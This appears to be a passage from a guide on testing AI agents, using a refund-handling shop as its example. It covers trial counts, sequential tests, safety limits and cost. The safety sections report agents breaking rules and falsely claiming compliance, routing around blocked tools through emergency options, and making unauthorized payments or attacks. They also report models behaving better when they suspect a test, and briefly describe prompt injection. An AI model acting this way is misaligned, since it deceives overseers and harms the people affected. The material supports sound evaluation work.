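Repeated trials reduce the uncertainty that comes from the agent's randomness, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. If the shop ran the grinder task a thousand times, it could estimate precisely how often the agent handles that customer correctly, but it would learn nothing about how the agent handles gift cards.

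Suppose 70 of the shop's tasks always pass, ten always fail and 20 pass half the time. The average score is 80. The variance of that score, as an estimate for all the requests the tasks represent, is:

(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / trials per task) / number of tasks

For this agent, the variance between tasks is 0.11 and the variance within them is 0.05. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

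| Design | Cost per version | Score on these same tasks | Score on new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one trial each | $40 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 100 tasks, five trials each | $200 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 500 tasks, one trial each | $200 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Five trials of each task are as good as five times as many tasks if the shop cares only about these tasks, but the extra trials barely help it estimate how the agent will do with other customers.

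*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated runs reduce uncertainty, using 16 models and 99 programming problems. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of problems had the same result all five times, so repetition could remove little noise. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating a model's 495 attempts with one prompt as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems.

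These were programming problems that a model answers in a single reply, and agents' results can vary more. Repeating trials also helps more when comparing two versions than when estimating one score, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between tasks. In an example Jarmak cites, sampling more answers to each question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Yang and Xu calculate that their 33-task comparison could detect a difference of 25 points with one trial per task and 14 points with three. Their calculation assumes the edit has a similar effect on every task. If an edit helps customers with gift cards and hurts those without order numbers, the result still depends on how many of each kind of customer the task set contains.

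New tasks cost money to write, which counts in favour of repetition. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of trials per task:

trials = √(variance within tasks / variance between tasks × cost of a task / cost of a trial)

If a task costs the shop $50 to write and is used for only one candidate, the best number of trials is seven or eight. The shop reuses each task for every candidate, so over 50 candidates the writing cost falls to $1 per use, and the best number is about one. For a task set that will be used for a long time, writing more tasks is therefore a better use of money than running more trials, although the shop should occasionally run two or three trials per task to measure the noise.

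### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated trials also answer a question that the average score can't. For one task, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent passes a task 75% of the time, then over three trials:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

The same agent looks almost perfect on one measure and unreliable on the other.

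For a whole evaluation set, the team calculates each measure for every task, then averages the results. Putting the average score into the formula instead gives the wrong answer. In the example with 20 uncertain tasks, the 70 reliable tasks always pass all three trials and each uncertain task does so 12.5% of the time, so pass^3 is 72.5%. Cubing the average score of 80% would give only 51%.

The true success rate on each task is unknown, so the team estimates it from trials. If a task succeeded in c of m trials, pass^k is estimated as C(c,k)/C(m,k), the share of possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. Four successes in five trials give an estimated pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 80% would give 51%, which is too high on average because it can count the same successful trial more than once.

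An agent can solve many more tasks at least once than it solves every time. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code attempted planning and optimization tasks three times each. It solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once but only seven in all three attempts. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one in all three attempts.

The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. A coding agent can make several attempts while automatic tests pick out one that works, so pass@k is relevant. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three programs that followed the rules reliably produced a better program, although three runs were far too few to rank the agents. The shop can't choose among several attempts at a refund. Each customer gets one conversation, and many bring the same kind of request, so pass^k is a better guide to whether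 the agent can be trusted with it.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A fixed-size test wastes trials when the result is obvious early on. But running an ordinary significance test after every batch, and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, raises the false-alarm rate to about 14% with five evenly spaced looks. A *sequential test* uses stopping rules, set in advance, that account for the repeated looks.

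Suppose the agent completes ordinary refunds 90% of the time, and the shop wants to know whether a candidate still does or has dropped to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of condemning a candidate that succeeds 90% of the time and a 10% chance of clearing one that succeeds 80% of the time. The standard method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score that starts at zero:

1. After each pass, add ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118. A pass is slightly more likely from a 90% agent.
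2. After each failure, add ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693. A failure is twice as likely from an 80% agent.
3. If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 or below, stop and clear the candidate.
4. If the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89 or above, stop and condemn it.
5. Otherwise, run another trial.

A candidate is cleared after 20 straight passes, which bring the score to −2.36, and rejected after five straight failures, which bring it to +3.47. One failure cancels about six passes, so a candidate that fails once needs 25 passes to be cleared instead of 20.

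Most candidates fall between these extremes. If the true rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 trials on average, roughly half as many as a fixed test with the same error rates would need. At $0.40 a trial, that is about $22 instead of $40. If the true rate is 85%, the average rises to nearly 80 trials and either verdict is about equally likely, so the shop should also set a maximum number of trials. Running trials in batches of ten saves time but reduces the cost savings, because the test can stop only at the end of a batch.

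The order of the tasks matters too. If the first 20 are all simple refunds, the candidate may pass before it has handled a difficult customer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which uses a Bayesian stopping rule, requires a random task order and an agent whose behaviour stays the same throughout the evaluation. The second condition would fail if the provider updated the model halfway through.

### "Inconclusive" as a result

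Teams need a plan for tests that reach their maximum number of runs without a clear result. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for agent tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. The framework calculates an interval for the agent's success rate and compares it with a threshold. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, and the framework sends the release to a person for review.

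Suppose the threshold is 85%. An agent that passes 45 of 50 trials has an interval from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive even though the observed rate is 90%. At the same rate, 180 passes in 200 trials would put the lower end just above 85%. Allowing for inconclusive results is better than forcing every result into pass or fail. The shop's 84 against 80 would count as inconclusive evidence of an improvement, and the shop should either run more tasks or accept that the question isn't worth more runs.

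Bhardwaj also claims to cut the cost of testing by 78% to 100% with the same statistical guarantees. The 78% comes from a sequential test that stopped after 22 trials on average, compared with 100 in a fixed test. But every trial in that experiment passed. As the refund example shows, a sequential test clears an agent fastest when it passes every trial, so 78% is close to the best case. For an agent with a 90% pass rate, the reduction would be about half. In an example where the pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 trials, but the paper's formula gives about 54.

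The paper also compares "fingerprints" of transcripts, which summarize features such as tool use, length and cost in 14 numbers. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while tests of the pass rate never detected any. However, the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, and the experiment included no deliberate regressions, so we can't tell how many of the detections were useful and how many were false alarms. A shift in length or tool use may be a good reason to read some transcripts, but it isn't evidence that the agent got worse.

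### Whether old transcripts can replace new runs

AgentAssay's claimed saving of 100% comes from its full configuration, which reached its verdicts from stored transcripts and ran no new trials. This can't work for a new version of an agent that has no transcripts yet, because detecting a regression requires transcripts from the new version, according to Bhardwaj's own theorem on stored transcripts.

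Old transcripts can't show what the candidate will do. In the order-number example, the agent began repeatedly asking customers for lost numbers only after the edit, so the shop wouldn't find that behaviour in any baseline conversation. Old transcripts are still useful for showing that the previous version broke a rule and for testing a new grader.

Under the theorem, the team can still make a smaller saving by reusing the baseline's transcripts and running only the candidate. This halves the cost of a comparison, from $80 to $40 per round for the shop.

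This saving is safe only if the baseline would still get the same results today. The baseline in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* got nearly the same results in two sessions, solving 103 of 512 trials in one and 97 in the other, and the results on individual tasks were closely correlated. But Yang and Xu's old instructions went from 117 to 83 between two attempts. A provider can also change a hosted model without notice, which would make the stored results out of date.

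Stored results cause a subtler error when the team has used them to choose the tasks. The shop built its regression suite from the 80 tasks that the baseline passed, so the stored score on that suite has to be 80 of 80. In the example with 20 uncertain tasks, the baseline passed about ten of those 80 by luck, and it would fail about five of the ten in a fresh run. A candidate identical to the baseline would therefore score about 75 and seem to have broken five tasks. To avoid this error, the shop has to rerun the baseline, at least on the regression suite.

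## Setting limits on unsafe behaviour

The shop held back its order-number candidate because the candidate had refunded $35 to a stranger. A margin on the pass rate can't rule out this kind of error, so unsafe actions need their own limits. The shop first has to decide which actions count as unsafe.

### What to count

For an agent with tools, the list should cover at least five kinds of event:

- The agent does something forbidden or irreversible, such as refunding the wrong order. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes damage done in the course of legitimate work, such as overwritten files, and payments that nobody confirmed.
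- It leaks data, for example by giving one customer another's address.
- It obeys instructions planted in text that it retrieves. A product review might say that support agents must refund the item in full. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.
- It acts beyond its authority, for example by granting a late refund that only a manager may approve.
- It gives a false report, such as telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the payments table shows none.

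It makes more sense to set the limits by harm than by root cause, because the shop loses the same $35 whether a typing mistake or a planted instruction misled the agent. The taxonomy sorts failures by root cause, which helps a developer choose a repair.

Grading only what an agent writes would miss much of its unsafe behaviour. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 never gave unsafe advice in text, but when given tools, it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of scenarios without added pressure and 85% of ambiguous ones. These rates probably don't apply to current agents, because Llama 3.1 is an old model.

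That study counted attempts as violations, while *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counted only actions that the agent carried out. The shop can record both. A payment that the tool refused cost no money, but it is a warning that the agent might find another way to pay. Mistakes that the agent later corrects should stay on the record too. Under one measure in *HAS-Bench* (2026), a single unsafe action fails the run even if the agent later repairs the damage.

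Code can detect many of these events from tool calls and database records, but somebody still has to check what it finds. The coded rules in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests. Some of those flags may have been correct, since an agent can ask for private data that it doesn't need. Even at the lower rate, 60 trials with harmless requests would have a 57% chance of producing at least one flag.

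### A prompt edit that raised violations

A developer at the shop might add the instruction "Don't end the conversation until the customer's problem is solved." *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how instructions like this affect rule-breaking. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven invented organizations. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a routine job that it can finish only by breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that still lacks a second signature. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent should do what the rules allow, then stop and report back.

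Each scenario has one version in which the rule is in an internal document and another in which the user states it. Code checks the logs and the final state of whatever the rule protects, so the agent can't improve its score by describing its actions favourably.

Twelve open models attempted the tasks with and without a set of changes to the harness that encouraged persistence. The changes added instructions to keep working until the job was done, plus up to six automatic messages that sent the agent back to work if it stopped early. Average violation rates rose in both versions:

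| Where the agent found the rule | Without the changes | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with the changes, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. Half of the 439 cases where an agent broke a rule only with the changes happened before any automatic message arrived, so those messages weren't the whole cause.

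Models varied widely around this average. With the changes, gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%, so the shop would have to measure the effect on its own model. Moving the refund rules from a retrieved page into the prompt might help, but this is a guess because Lee and colleagues put the rule in the user's message instead.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 then read the final reports from 178 violations. In 60 of them, the agent falsely claimed to have followed the rule, so a team that relied on its agent's reports would have missed at least a third of these violations.

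All of these scenarios force the agent to choose between finishing the job and following the rule. Most everyday work doesn't, so 43.6% does not estimate how often agents break rules in normal use. The increase, measured over 2,328 matched pairs of runs for each position of the rule, is more informative. However, each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the study included no proprietary models.

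### Counting needless refusals

An agent that refuses every refund will never pay a stranger. Suppose the shop's agent makes 10 unsafe payments in 100 trials, and a new prompt then makes it refuse half of all requests at random. It will make about five unsafe payments in 100 trials, but only because it acts less often. When it does act, it is just as careless as before.

*SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, deals with this by dividing the number of violations by the number of runs in which the agent acted. In the shop's example, that gives 10 violations in 100 runs before the edit and 5 in 50 after it, so the rate stays at 10%. *SABER* also counts late refusals, where the agent raises a safety concern only after it has done the damage.

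This calculation doesn't show how many honest customers the agent turned away. To measure that, the shop can pair its task about a friend's order number, where the agent should refuse, with a matching task where the order is the customer's own and the agent should pay. Lee and colleagues include a similar control, a version of each scenario with no rule, so the same action is allowed. They found that gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool at all, so some of its apparent obedience was failure to do the job.

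### Limits by severity

Needless refusals annoy customers, but the shop can apologize and pay the refund the next day. It may never recover money sent to a stranger, and it can't take back a leaked address. The shop could set limits like these:

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong person | One confirmed case blocks release |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | One confirmed case blocks release |
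| Planted instruction that moves money or data | One confirmed case blocks release |
| False statement that a refund has gone through | At most 1% of trials |
| Needless refusal | At most 5% of permitted requests |
| Forbidden payment stopped by the tool | No fixed limit, but somebody reads the transcript |

"Confirmed" means that a person has read the transcript and ruled out a fault in the grader, the task or the test environment. The event doesn't have to happen again to be confirmed, so the five clean reruns of the $35 payment don't clear the candidate.

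Combining these events into one safety percentage would hide the most serious ones. Suppose two candidates each go through 300 safety trials. The first needlessly refuses nine customers and scores 97%. The second pays two strangers, needlessly refuses one customer and scores 99%. The shop should reject the second candidate even though it scores higher. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends making each category of risk a separate test objective.

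A single overall percentage can also obscure which kinds of tasks an edit made less safe. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the changes raised document-rule violations by 22.3 percentage points in tasks about bypassing restrictions. In tasks about data leaks, the rise was 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Checking that a rate is within its permitted limit also takes enough trials. If the shop sees two needless refusals in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 6.2% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the shop would need no more than one needless refusal in 100 trials, or four in 200.

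When a grave event blocks a candidate, the shop also has to check the version its customers are using, because that version may have the same weakness.

### What a clean test leaves possible

If an agent commits a violation in a share r of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

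r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At $0.40 a trial, this gives the shop:

| Trials with no violation | Rate still possible | Violations in 10,000 similar conversations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | up to about 500 | $24 |
| 300 | about 1% | up to about 100 | $120 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to about 10 | $1,200 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. They also apply only to conversations like those in the test.

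Under the rule that one case blocks release, a team that tests less will be blocked less often. An agent that pays the wrong person in 0.5% of trials has a 74% chance of getting through 60 trials without doing so, but only a 5% chance of getting through 600. To prevent this, the shop has to decide in advance how many clean trials it requires.

The shop also cannot keep repeating a failed test until the agent passes. An agent with a 2% violation rate has a 30% chance of completing 60 trials without a violation, and a 65% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The count should restart only after a repair, because the earlier trials then no longer describe the agent.

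### Getting more from a small test set

The shop can learn much more from 60 trials if they all test a dangerous situation. Suppose 2% of its customers give an order number that isn't theirs. Only about six of 300 ordinary trials would include this situation. If the shop instead runs 60 varied trials of it and sees no wrong payment, the agent makes wrong payments in at most about 5% of these conversations, or 0.1% of all conversations. Supporting the same limit with ordinary trials would take 3,000 clean results and cost $1,200 instead of $24. The 0.1% limit depends on the 2% estimate and doesn't cover wrong payments that happen in other ways.

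The hardest tests are often those where the agent cannot safely do what the user asked. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), leading models acted unsafely in 26.8% to 40.0% of such cases, compared with 5.4% to 7.4% of cases where a safe route existed. The gap also appeared across 408 matched pairs of cases. A safety test set made up mostly of cases with an easy safe route would therefore make an agent look much safer than it is. The result also suggests giving the agent a safe option, such as a tool that transfers the user to a person.

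How often an agent does something seriously harmful depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found only four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and no others as severe. A random sample of ordinary transcripts would almost certainly have missed all four. The two figures cover different models and events, and the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts as showing signs such as public web addresses.

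The shop should set the agent's permissions so that the most harmful actions are impossible. If the payment tool refuses any order that doesn't belong to the verified customer, an ordinary software test can check that refusal and get the same result on every run. A prompt can't give the same assurance, especially when the agent has no way to see the danger. In Yang and Xu's robot study, all seven cases of the arm touching the table on unseen tasks occurred with improved harnesses. The part that touched the table was 12 mm below the point whose position the tools reported, so the agent couldn't have known of the danger. Yang and Xu conclude that the software controlling the arm's movements must enforce clearance from the table.

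Permissions can have gaps, though. In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read 178 violations. The most common route, used in 52 of them, was an exception path that the agent took after the tools had blocked the normal one. In one run, Gemma 4 26B tried to sign an approval under another person's name. The tool rejected the signature, so the agent released 14 orders through an emergency option. The emergency options required a reason, but an agent can always write one. If the shop needs an override for late refunds, the override should require a manager's own login.

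Releasing to a few customers first limits the harm from anything the tests and permissions miss. If the candidate makes a wrong payment in 0.1% of conversations, a full release would cause about ten wrong payments a month. Giving it 5% of conversations would cut that to about one every two months, but the fault could then take months to appear.

### Whether test results carry over to use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts made before release with behaviour afterwards. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a new one. It then counted instances of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour and compared the rates with those in real use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in all. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might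 be forecast as 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were off by a factor of about ten, and the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

This is encouraging evidence for common faults, but most of it comes from chat, where a bad reply doesn't move money. OpenAI also replayed coding-agent sessions, using another model to simulate the tools. The shop could similarly replay real conversations up to the point where the customer gives an order number, then let the candidate take the next step with a simulated payment tool. This shows what the candidate does, which grading old transcripts can't, though a single step won't reveal a mistake that develops over several turns.

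Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

Models now often recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts received a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

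One small experiment measured how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers only one environment and peralice calls it tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a safety test very misleading.

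The shop could try the same comparison on its own safety tasks. If the number of violations falls when the prompt mentions a test, the agent's clean results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with real customers. If the number stays the same, the agent may have recognized the test both times, so the shop should also use realistic names, orders and messages.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when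 the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The shop should block a release if the agent pays a stranger in a test, even if the agent wrote that the stranger was probably fictional.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that it had regressed in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. It didn't always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be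 unsafe.

OpenAI did not let the gain in ability make up for false reports and actions beyond the model's authority. The decision shows that a company can enforce such a standard even when it loses a lot by doing so, though nobody can know how much harm it prevented. Jain's explanation also combines a comparison with the previous model and a judgment about whether the new one was safe enough. The shop needs both tests, because comparing the new version only with its baseline would not have revealed the weakness in the payment tool that the two versions shared.

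## Measuring cost and setting a budget

A version of the agent can stay within every safety limit and still cost too much to run. Qwen Code's release 0.1.5, for example, raised token use without solving more tasks. The shop therefore records the cost of each trial next to its result.

### What one task costs

Providers usually charge different prices for three kinds of token. Fresh input is text the model hasn't processed before, output is text it writes, and cached input is text the provider has already processed for an earlier step and can reuse at a discount. For GPT-5.4, Qian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSaddler*, give prices of $2.50, $15.00 and $0.25 per million tokens respectively. At those prices, one of the shop's trials might cost:

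| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 40,000 tokens | $0.10 |
| Cached input | 400,000 tokens | $0.10 |
| Output | 10,000 tokens | $0.15 |
| Identity-check service | 1 call | $0.05 |
| Total | | $0.40 |

The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so a 20-step run with an average of 20,000 earlier tokens per step resends 400,000 tokens in total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rereading cached text was the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bill at every stage of a programming task, even though cached tokens were the cheapest kind.

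A small edit can remove that discount. Providers can generally reuse text only up to the first difference from an earlier request, so putting the current time at the top of the prompt makes everything after it count as fresh input. The 400,000 tokens would then cost $1.00 instead of $0.10, and the trial would cost $1.30.

Cost records can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the costs on a public leaderboard from its token logs. Most of the listed costs matched, but two runs were listed at about ten and twelve times their recalculated cost, apparently because the logs counted cached tokens twice. Runs of OpenAI's o3 model were listed at five times their recalculated cost because the model's price had since fallen. The shop should store token counts as well as dollars, and use the same price list to calculate the cost of both versions.

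The order in which versions are tested can also affect their measured cost, because the first may leave text in the cache that makes the second cheaper to run. Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by charging the first model call of every trial at the fresh-input price. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead uses each model's typical rate of cache reuse in live traffic, which gives a better forecast of the bill. Qian and colleagues' method suits a comparison between versions.

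Retries belong in the cost of the task that needed them. Waiting time is harder to price, so the shop reports it in seconds. The differences can be large: in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured between 1.5 and 13.5 minutes per task for leading models. (A later section describes a latency saving that users rejected.)

When the agent fails, an employee has to sort out the refund. If that takes four minutes at $30 an hour, each failure costs another $2. Some jobs need a person to judge the result even when the agent succeeds. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, adds about $0.28 to every attempt for the 20 seconds a person spends inspecting the picture.

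### Why the average hides expensive runs

Suppose 90 of the baseline's 100 trials cost $0.25 each and the other ten, which are longer, cost $1.75 each. The mean is $0.40, but no trial costs close to that, and the ten long trials account for 44% of the spending. Suppose a candidate has 92 trials at $0.20 and eight at $2.70. Its mean is also $0.40, even though most trials cost less than before and the most expensive ones cost 54% more.

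The 95th percentile, the cost that 95% of trials don't exceed, shows the change by rising from $1.75 to $2.70. With 100 trials, it depends on only a few conversations, so a small movement means little, and reading the five most expensive transcripts is usually more informative. The mean is still the right figure for a budget. A developer who budgeted for 200 trials using the median of $0.25 would expect to pay $50 but be billed $80.

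More expensive runs don't seem to succeed much more often. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 programming tasks, four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and token use on the same task differed by up to 30 times between runs. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

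The shop could make the harness stop the agent at $2 and pass the customer to a person. That would shorten the candidate's eight long trials, but any of them that would have succeeded would now fail. Because the limit changes the agent, the shop has to test it like any other change and use the same limit in testing and in live use.

### What a success costs

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. This gives the measure that *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes:

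cost per success = cost per trial / success rate

Suppose the shop considers a smaller model that costs less per trial but succeeds less often:

| | Current model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Success rate | 80% | 55% |
| Cost per success, with retries | $0.50 | about $0.55 |
| Cost per task, with a $2 repair after each failure and no retries | $0.80 | $1.20 |

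The last row is the cost of the trial plus the expected repair cost: 0.40 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.80, and 0.30 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.20. For 10,000 requests a month, the smaller model would cut the provider's bill from $4,000 to $3,000 and raise the cost of repairs from $4,000 to $9,000. If different departments pay those two bills, the change could easily look like a saving. The smaller model is cheaper overall only if a repair costs less than $0.40.

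The cost calculation has to include failed trials. *SkillJuror* (2026) includes them by dividing total spending on all attempts by the number of passes. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* averages cost over completed runs only and reports the cost of failure separately. Without that separate figure, an average over successes omits the money spent on failures. For example, if eight of the baseline's ten expensive trials failed, its successful trials would cost only $0.29 on average.

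The retry formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) points out that tasks differ in difficulty, so those that fail the first time tend to be the ones where a retry helps least. In the earlier example, 70 tasks always pass, ten always fail and 20 pass half the time. Retrying the 20 failures costs $8 and produces about five more successes, or $1.60 per extra success. Retrying the remaining 15 costs $2.40 per extra success. A limit on retries is essential because the ten tasks that always fail would otherwise keep adding to the cost indefinitely.

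Like pass@k, cost per success suits jobs where the agent can safely try again, such as programming with good automatic tests. Refunds can't be safely retried, so the repair calculation fits the shop better, as long as it covers only failures that money can fix. Payments to strangers still have their own limit.

For work that has to succeed every time, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) divides the total cost of a test by the number of tasks that passed all 20 trials. Among 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per ordinary success, at $0.127, but ranked third on this measure, while GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. The measure helps when choosing a dependable agent, but it doesn't predict the cost of a future task.

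### The frontier of cost and quality

One version *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both cost and quality and better on one of them. The versions that no other version dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. Suppose the shop has four versions:

| Version | Success rate | Cost per trial | Cost per task with $2 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 55% | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Baseline | 80% | $0.40 | $0.80 |
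| Longer prompt | 78% | $0.45 | $0.89 |
| Second model checks each refund | 86% | $0.55 | $0.83 |

The baseline dominates the longer prompt, and the other three versions are on the frontier. With a ceiling of $0.50 a trial, the shop would choose the baseline, the most successful version it can afford. With a floor of 85% success, it would choose the version with the second model. With a floor of 50%, it would choose the smaller model, so setting the floor carelessly low can lead to choosing a poor agent. The shop can also choose by including repair costs, without setting either limit. If a repair costs $2, the baseline is cheapest overall, but above $2.50 the version with the second model is cheaper.

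These positions are estimates. The two-point difference between the longer prompt and the baseline could easily be chance, although the shop still has no reason to pay more for the longer prompt. Srinivasan and Menzies compared 35 pairs of neighbouring agents on the frontiers of seven benchmarks and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy for 27 of them. On 48 programming tasks, a run costing $34 scored 14.6 points below one costing $171, and even that difference wasn't significant. The cheaper agent may still be much worse, so there is reason to test both on more tasks before paying five times as much.

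Public comparisons of agents used to leave out cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued that benchmarks should measure cost alongside accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) summarizes the reason: without a measure of cost, agents can make unlimited model calls for tiny gains. Several leaderboards now report both. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists two agents tied at 56% on airline customer service, one costing $42.11 and the other $11.36. Princeton has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

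Artificial Analysis began reporting average cost per task in June 2026, when its examples ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5. Its *Comparison of Models* now shows a frontier and breaks down each model's cost by token type. These figures can help the shop decide which models to try, but they can't replace the shop's own test because they come from other tasks and another harness.

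### Keeping edits that only save money

A gate that accepts only higher scores will reject every edit that makes the agent cheaper and no better. Qian and colleagues studied this problem with ParetoSaddler, a system in which one model repeatedly edits another agent's harness. Each round works like this:

1. The current harness attempts three training tasks, three times each.
2. The editing model reads the transcripts, looks for failures and waste, and writes an edit.
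3. The edited harness attempts the same tasks, again three times each.
4. A gate compares quality and cost. If it admits the edit, the new harness goes on to a larger development set and can serve as a starting point for later rounds.

To allow for noise, the gate randomly reweights the recorded runs 10,000 times and recalculates the results each time. It admits an edit if at least 70% of the recalculations show either higher quality, regardless of cost, or lower cost with a quality loss of no more than ten points. This is far too lenient for a release, but admitted edits only go on to more testing. At the end, the team chooses a version to use by looking at the frontier or by picking the cheapest version that meets a minimum quality.

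In one round, the agent already completed all nine trials, but it read entire emails and looked up contacts one at a time. An edit that shortened the email results and let it look up several contacts at once cut cost by 40%, from $0.824 to $0.494 a task, while quality stayed at 100%. A gate based only on quality would have rejected the edit because no score could rise. On the 65 development tasks, the edit cut cost by about 16%, from $0.64 to $0.54 a task, and quality went from 54.36% to 55.90%. Another edit saved 40% on its three training tasks and about 3% on the development set. Both edits still saved money on the development set, but three tasks gave a very poor estimate of how much.

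Qian and colleagues then tested the selected harnesses on unseen tasks, 22 from ClawMark (simulated office work) and 300 from GAIA2 (a simulated environment that changes while the agent works):

| Harness | ClawMark quality | ClawMark cost | GAIA2 quality | GAIA2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.86% | $1.17 | 56.22% | $0.78 |
| AutoSaddler, quality only | 73.86% | $1.24 | 57.33% | $0.61 |
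| Meta-Harness, quality end of frontier | 73.25% | $1.06 | 54.33% | $0.83 |
| Meta-Harness, cost end of frontier | 70.50% | $0.97 | 55.44% | $0.80 |
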